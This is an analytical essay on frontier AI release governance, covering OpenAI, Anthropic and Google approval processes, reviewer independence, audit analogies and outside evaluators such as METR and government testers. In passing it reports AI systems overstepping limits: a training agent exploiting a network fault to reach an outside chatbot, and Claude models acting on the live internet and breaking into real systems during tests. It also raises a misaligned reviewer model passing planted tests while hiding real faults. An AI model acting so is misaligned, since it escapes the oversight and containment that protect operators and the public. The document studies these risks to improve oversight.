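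OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report to avoid helping attackers, but that does not justify withholding how many advisers objected. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of what its alignment tests could not show, and cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Leadership may have understood this when it approved the launch, but readers got the fuller warning only after the model was in use.

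### Reviews before the launch decision

In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety process that begins long before launch. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the process divides a model's life into research, use by staff and external release. Before a model can move to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or postpone the release.

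During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the internet and monitors everything they write, because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside this isolated environment, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Some tests replay records of staff coding sessions to see how the new model would act in them. OpenAI regards giving staff access as a major change in risk, since the model can then reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems.

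External release requires a wider set of safety tests, new automated attacks and a published system card. For the most capable models, OpenAI adds testing by outsiders. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff used the model, which can reveal problems that no test was designed to find.

Reviewing staff use separately from launch makes it easier to refuse a model. A reviewer who objects to staff use doesn't have to cancel a launch that customers are expecting, and the company has probably spent less on the model by that point. The weakness is that, in the Japanese account, the Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage but doesn't have to. The board committee oversees the process, but it is unclear who conducts the ordinary review and whether they can refuse a model that leadership wants to move forward.

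The authority to stop work also matters, as an incident in September showed. An agent in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Its systems now halt a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An automatic stop is relatively easy to justify because a false alarm mostly wastes computing time. People still decide whether to approve a release, and a mistaken approval may be much harder to reverse.

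### When advisers and executives disagree

Suppose Okafor, who wanted to hold back the model in the earlier example, sits on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and Ruiz is the chief executive. Okafor persuades the group to recommend against release. Ruiz can reject the recommendation and launch the model. The board committee can demand the documents and the board can reverse the decision, but the group has no power to delay the launch until they act. If the board acts a week later, it can withdraw a model that OpenAI hosts, but it cannot undo any help attackers have already received.

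At Anthropic, Ruiz would receive Okafor's objection with the Risk Report. Ruiz would need the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who might share Okafor's view, so the officer's judgement and independence from the chief executive would be very important. If the officer agreed with Ruiz, the release could go ahead without further approval unless marginal risk was the deciding factor. The board and the Trust would hear of the decision, and could learn of Okafor's objection if they also received the feedback.

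At Google, Okafor's influence would depend on who sits on the governance function, whose approval Google requires before general release. Independent safety experts would have a real veto, but executives with products to launch would not be much of a check. Google's public wording is consistent with either.

The public might never hear of the dispute at any of the three companies. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, but it could report that the safeguards are sufficient without disclosing that the recommendation was divided. Anthropic does not promise to publish its internal feedback. OpenAI is more open about safety incidents, and any employee can propose that it disclose one. If staff disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides, which gives it more authority over publishing incidents than over releasing models.

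When AI companies have no duty to publish their decisions, outsiders depend on journalists and former staff to learn about them. Roose (2024) reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The public learned about the test more than a year later, and only because a former OpenAI employee spoke to a newspaper.

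### Whether executives should have the last word

Executives benefit from a release in ways that the people it might harm do not. A company that delays a release can lose revenue, customers and its lead over competitors. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that OpenAI's pauses would lengthen release cycles and that its extra monitoring would reduce profit margins.

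A company that would bear only part of the damage from an attack can profit from releasing a model too early, even when the executive deciding is honest and the risk estimate is correct. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of in three months with better safeguards, would earn the company $300 million and create a 1% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so society would be better off if the company waited. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its expected loss is $50 million, and it comes out $250 million ahead by releasing early. If the executives also lean towards the lower end of an uncertain risk estimate, as people often do when they want something, early release will look even more profitable to them.

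David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It did delay parts of Astra's development and release, which supports the second claim. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because someone who oversees these reports can see how well the evidence matches the conclusions. But his complaint about culture does not show that leadership overruled its advisers on any particular model.

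In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI staff used to be able to disagree openly, and that their own dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three worked on safety at the company. Korbak had helped investigate why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. They addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, among others.

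The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, so it is weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed the employees, but it is better evidence of a weakness in the approval process. The advisory group learns about a safeguard's flaws mainly from the staff who build and test it. If those staff keep quiet, the group may recommend release in good faith, and neither leadership nor the board will see a reason to question the recommendation.

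There are still good reasons to let executives decide. A chief executive is a named person whom a board can dismiss and legislators can question, whereas OpenAI did not identify the members of its advisory group when it published the framework. If the group made the final decision, nobody outside the company would know whom to blame for a bad one. Executives can also carry out what they decide. Only they can pause a large training run or give monitoring a fifth more computing power, and Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's pause on new releases in November.

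Executives are also better placed to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk of severe harm, but the company's framework does not list a model's benefits among the group's inputs. Defenders use working demonstrations of software flaws to find out whether the flaws are serious. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build them with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. A group that looks only at risk is not well suited to deciding how much of this defensive work to give up to make attacks harder.

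Executives also weigh revenue, however, and it is the consideration they have most reason to overvalue. The argument from accountability is also weaker than it first appears, because outsiders cannot tell whether an executive ignored a warning or never received it. OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing the advisory group's recommendation, any conditions and the number of members who disagreed, none of which would help an attacker.

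A company could also let executives stop a release but not approve one alone. Anthropic already comes close to this when a decision depends on marginal risk, because the board and the Trust must then agree. OpenAI could hold any launch the Safety Advisory Group recommended against until the board committee approved it. Ruiz could still cancel any release, but would have to persuade people who do not report to the chief executive before overruling Okafor. Some useful models would reach the public later. The committee would need its own staff and enough time to read the evidence.

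## Keeping reviewers independent of product teams

A board committee that can block a launch still depends on reviewers to read the evidence on its behalf. If those reviewers work for the executive who wants the launch, the committee may never hear their doubts. Reviewers are independent when their pay, careers and reporting lines do not depend on the people who want the launch. In practice, this means meeting seven conditions that anyone with access to a company's records could check.

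| Condition | What would show that a company meets it |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | The board, or a committee of it, appoints the reviewer and alone can dismiss them |
| Pay and promotion | No bonus depends on the launch, and product managers have no say in the reviewer's appraisal |
| Budget and computing power | The reviewer has an allocation that the product team cannot cut |
| Access | The reviewer can test the version that customers will get, with its safeguards on and off |
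| Time | The reviewer has a minimum period, and the launch moves if the work runs over |
| Authority to stop | The launch waits until the reviewer agrees or a higher body overrules the objection in writing |
| Freedom to publish | The reviewer can make an objection public without management's consent, leaving out details that would help an attacker |

If one condition is not met, the others can be useless. Okafor could have a veto and a direct line to the board but lack the computing power to run the test that would justify a veto. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the team never got near that share and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests. The team did research,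 not launch reviews, but a reviewer who needs to run large tests would face the same problem.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as compliance officers, who support and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that checks the other two for the board.

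Under the IIA's 2020 version of the model, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, meets with them without management present, and approves the team's plan and resources. The auditors decline to assess work they were recently responsible for. The second line has weaker protection. Its leaders may report to the board, but the IIA considered them "never fully independent from management", because their advice is part of how management makes decisions.

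The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) replaced that version in July. Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the new definition of the second line is so broad that it could include finance, information security and even production supervisors. Information security staff, for example, run their own controls and also advise other teams on theirs.

AI companies have the same difficulty with their safety staff. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, counts safety training and limits on access among the first line's tasks. A safeguards team therefore belongs in the first line because it builds the refusal training and filters, even if its members see themselves as a check on the product team. A safety advisory body such as OpenAI's belongs in the second line. Internal audit would examine whether the advisers received sound evidence and whether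 executives followed the company's rules.

The people who built a classifier are often the best able to judge it, so the first two lines tend to merge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models and oversees the design of its framework, then judges whether safeguards are sufficient under both. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, and decides with the chief executive whether the resulting safeguards are good enough. An officer who found them inadequate would partly be criticising their own work. In October 2024 the post passed from the chief technology officer to the chief science officer, both Anthropic co-founders.

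The third line is mostly missing from the published rules. OpenAI provides for audits of its security but not for an internal audit of its release decisions. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy but doesn't specify who conducts them. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The Code lets companies decide who does this.

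Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that an internal audit team could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a point of contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that senior management can capture it. There is little evidence that the model as a whole reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey reported that their organisations used the model. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perception could be wrong.

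### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Much stronger evidence about reviewers' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

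Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one of them under the old system. In the other group, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
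- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

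Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, they could not measure the effect of each. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat readings would do little if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. An AI company that moved its reviewers to a new reporting line but never checked their work might therefore gain very little.

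The comparison is limited because an engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. A second team could still repeat a random fifth of the red-team tests and compare the results. Gujarat also had a regulator that often punished plants when it had evidence of violations, whereas an honest internal review might have no consequences if executives can ignore it.

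### Boeing and Columbia

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on aircraft manufacturers' own employees to carry out many safety checks on its behalf. It does so because these employees know the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer could choose these employees and have them report to its own managers.

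Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted during certification. Of the respondents who acted for the FAA, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

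Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated checks, and Boeing also withheld information about the software from the agency's own staff. The delegates had the expertise and access that a reviewer needs, but their careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were checking. In 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each new delegate and made it illegal for a delegate's supervisors to interfere.

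NASA's weakness was in the funding and authority of its safety work. Foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch in January 2003. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. In effect, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) criticised a system in which the shuttle programme funded much of the safety work meant to check it.

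The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. An AI company could similarly give someone outside the product team control over the pass mark for jailbreak tests. Nobody could then launch a model that fell below the mark, or exempt a group of users from the filters, without that person's signature. That person would have more power than a reviewer who comments on a finished safety case, because by then the product team may already have settled the standard and the exceptions.

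### What AI companies disclose about their reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough to check some of the seven conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Leadership appoints the members and the chair | A member of staff; the policy does not specify who can dismiss them |
| Pay and promotion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
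| Budget and computing power | Leadership provides the resources | Oversees resources for carrying out the policy |
| Access | Reviews test reports and can ask for deeper tests | Receives the Risk Report and the feedback on it |
| Time | No stated minimum | No stated minimum |
| Authority to stop | None | Approval required alongside the chief executive's |
| Freedom to publish | No stated right | Non-disparagement terms may not block public safety concerns |

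Members of OpenAI's group serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. If Okafor opposed a launch in March and the term ended in June, Ruiz, as chief executive, could choose someone else. OpenAI reasonably wants both continuity and fresh perspectives, but a single three-year term with staggered starting dates would provide both without making members depend on leadership for renewal. The group can also consult independent experts, which helps if members know that they lack expertise, but it isn't required to do so.

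Anthropic's officer has more power to stop a release, but is also a co-founder with a large stake in the company, which is odd for an independent reviewer. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and without going through the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, staff must be able to send it to a board member. These channels are better suited to reporting a broken rule than to disputing a judgement that the remaining risk is low.

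Most of what outsiders know about how long testers get comes from leaks. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but gave some testers less than a week with its o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Former staff also criticised the company for testing earlier versions of models instead of the final ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. Faster tests could make up for some of the lost time, but people may still need weeks to think of an attack that nobody has automated.

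Outsiders cannot assess pay and promotion at either company. A reviewer who holds shares gains from a successful launch even without a launch bonus, and neither company publishes its reviewers' shareholdings. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a request for computing power was refused, or which version of a model the reviewers tested, unless the company or an employee discloses it. The companies could publish when reviewers received the final model and the evidence, whether any reviewer's bonus depended on the launch, and whether reviewers got the tests they asked for.

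### What separation costs

Reviewers who have never built a safeguard may not know where to look for its faults. A company can recruit experienced reviewers from its safety teams, but Gomez and colleagues warn that these reviewers might audit controls they recently helped design unless they first spend a cooling-off period away from that work. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a one-year cooling-off period would span about three releases, and some of what the reviewer knew would be out of date by the end.

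Formal audits are also slow. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, about half the interval between major releases. Internal audit is therefore better suited to checking the approval process between launches than to approving each model. Such checks can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but attackers got in through a known flaw it had not patched.

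Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. The company can then show its most sensitive material only to its own auditors, though the specialists may have to rely on answers they cannot verify.

Separation can also delay repairs. Anthropic's rapid retraining of its classifiers against new jailbreaks would be harder if testers had to pass every finding through a separate department. The company could let testers and builders work on the repair together, then have someone who took no part decide whether the result is adequate. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) similarly argues that independence does not require complete isolation. It cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals did not think sharing responsibilities with the second line threatened internal audit's independence. But people are poor judges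 of their own independence, and Gujarat's auditors could probably have given equally reassuring answers.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models could make it easier to keep reviewers independent, because they can read far more material than people and start immediately. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Anthropic already uses AI to look for jailbreaks, and Claude has reviewed part of a Risk Report.

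A model used as a reviewer is less independent of the company than an employee, because its developer trains it, writes its instructions and decides what happens to its findings. It has no bonus or career to protect, but it can't resign as an employee can. It may also share the faults of the models it reviews. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models tended to rate their own summaries above other text that human judges considered equally good. Those models are old, and favoring one's own summaries is a much smaller fault than overlooking a danger, but a company should test for this bias before it relies on a model's approval.

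The repeat readings in Gujarat suggest one way to do so. Staff outside the product team could plant known faults in safeguards and development records, count how many the AI reviewer finds, and have people redo a random 20% of its reviews. A second model from another developer might catch faults that the company's own models share, but the company would have to give it access to confidential material. Planted faults mainly test the reviewer's competence, because a misaligned model that recognised them as a test could report every one and still fail to report a real fault.

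## Outside reviewers and government testing

Reviewers from outside an AI company don't have to please its managers, but they usually see only what the company agrees to show them. Most can criticise a release but have no power to stop it. Some test models before release. Others read the company's argument that a model is safe, and since October 2026 a few have worked inside Anthropic alongside its staff.

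| Outsider | What they examine | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report without most of its redactions | Can publish criticism |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Can publish conclusions, but Anthropic can redact evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies choose to submit | Can advise the company |
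| US government testers | Models before release | Testing alone gives no veto, but the government restricted one model in June 2026 |
| Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice | Models, when the developer appoints them | Can report results to the developer |
| European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Auditors under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 | Whether a company's controls work | Can report to a committee of the board |

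### Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust finds that the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

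The first condition leaves a gap because a model that could help someone make a known weapon, but does little to speed up AI research, is not "highly capable" in this sense. Anthropic could redact most of its evidence about that model's filters and still not need an outside reviewer unless the Trust asked for one.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only when its situation looks like training. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success must not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic either, and they may not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with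 anyone there.

Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any hidden material matters to their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

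Outside reviewers normally receive a report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days of receiving it. Their comments could therefore appear about five weeks after the board and the Trust get the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

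### Whether review became compulsory in November 2026

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy before its stock market debut. That part is almost certainly the threshold for automated AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found the change in a share prospectus that Anthropic amended on 10 November, but no separate announcement.

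A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the main reason that the pace of progress has doubled. Anthropic may count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It based its November decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

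The decision commits Anthropic to some outside review. Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to publish Risk Reports on its security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments and jailbreak testing, and to have at least one disinterested outsider review them. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports at least every six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

The full review procedure probably did not become compulsory immediately. It applies to reports that cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model was one. But the policy defines the threshold partly by the company's rate of progress while treating individual models as crossing it, so someone could argue that the models already producing the faster progress are highly capable. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

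### What reviewers have agreed with and disputed

METR has carried out most of the published reviews. It has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low but dispute the company's reasoning.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

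METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had only Anthropic's report to go on. It also relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

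Reviews can also lead a company to revise its case. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, one from February and one from March, and described how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 report was about how large a speed-up the company was getting from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

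METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible, but readers who needed to know how close the call was could not tell from it.

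METR also made its own measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that scores on one index of ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the threshold of two lies well inside both ranges, METR could not tell whether Anthropic had crossed it, even with unusually good access.

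Some outside reviewers also test safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which reviewers could easily have missed by only reading a description of the systems.

Tests just before a release are often much narrower. METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to study how much it might speed up AI research. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had followed its policy or to assess the model's alignment. A reader told only that METR tested the model before release could easily assume it had done both.

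### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who work from documents depend on the company's honesty. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts, but they had to assume that many of its answers were in good faith. An evaluator who can search the company's records and question its engineers can check more of those answers.

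Amodei committed Anthropic to this kind of access in September 2026. Embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and use of internal tools.

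*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. These terms are better than those under which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument, but Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive details. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) said that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger if speed is the problem, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

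Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not deserve that trust because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's conflict rules for Risk Report reviewers cover relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who work in the same building.

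METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study apart from free use of the company's models, so it lacks the most obvious motive to please Anthropic, but it still needs access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its reliance on good relations with companies had affected how it designed a pilot assessment. For example, it let companies drop out silently and objected to redactions only when it had strong grounds. Evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests that such pressure matters even when reviewers mean to be honest. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could better resist this pressure if they had a contract that the company could not end early and a fixed right to see certain records.

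These evaluators lack the legal powers of a bank regulator, as Gyges points out. But METR published an uncomfortable finding about the August report five days before Anthropic decided it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced that decision, although Anthropic had its own data and might have reached the same view anyway.

### Testing by governments

Governments have tested frontier models before release since at least 2024. That year, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the two countries' AI safety institutes, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the effectiveness of the model's safeguards.

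The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has had the clearest influence on safeguards, because companies have fixed many of the jailbreaks it found. Its access to models depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

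Testing can cause harm. During a cybersecurity test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In three other incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Testers often need a model without safeguards to find out what it can do, so they need containment as good as the developer's.

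In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 covers government access to frontier models before release. Three agencies have relevant expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, succeeded the American safety institute and specialises in testing models. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and knows how states attack computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Together, they can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attackers, which a private evaluator usually can't do.

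Early access lets an agency warn a developer, but the agency needs further authority to hold a model back. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so developers have reason to take its warnings seriously. Outsiders have struggled to judge how the American system works, and Ruberry reported growing concern about the lack of transparency around the administration's AI security framework.

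The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with executives of six companies on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to check themselves. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
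2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord resembles the three lines model with an external auditor added. The auditor judges the controls, which is a narrower task than judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can only report the findings. The committee has more influence, but the accord does not require its approval before a launch. The accord is also voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start".

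Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company makes that decision, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such orders are much less effective once people have downloaded the model's weights.

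### Whether an outsider should be able to block a release

In 2026, Amodei called for third-party testing that could block a release. This would go well beyond Anthropic's own policy, which lets executives proceed with a release regardless of what reviewers write. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development.

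One argument for giving outside testers a veto over releases is that executives have an incentive to release early, and a critical report published a month after release cannot undo an attack. Companies can also easily avoid a tester without a veto, as Anthropic did when it refused British testing. A veto would also likely make companies answer testers' questions faster, because the launch would depend on the answers.

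A reviewer with the power to veto a release would still need a standard for using it. METR thought that Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 was inadequate, but also that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If reviewers had to block any model whose developer had not proved its case, METR would have had to stop a release that it believed was safe. If they could block only models they thought too dangerous, METR would have let the release go ahead despite the inadequate evidence. The first rule is stricter and gives developers a strong reason to produce better evidence, while under the second a developer could benefit from showing the reviewer as little as possible.

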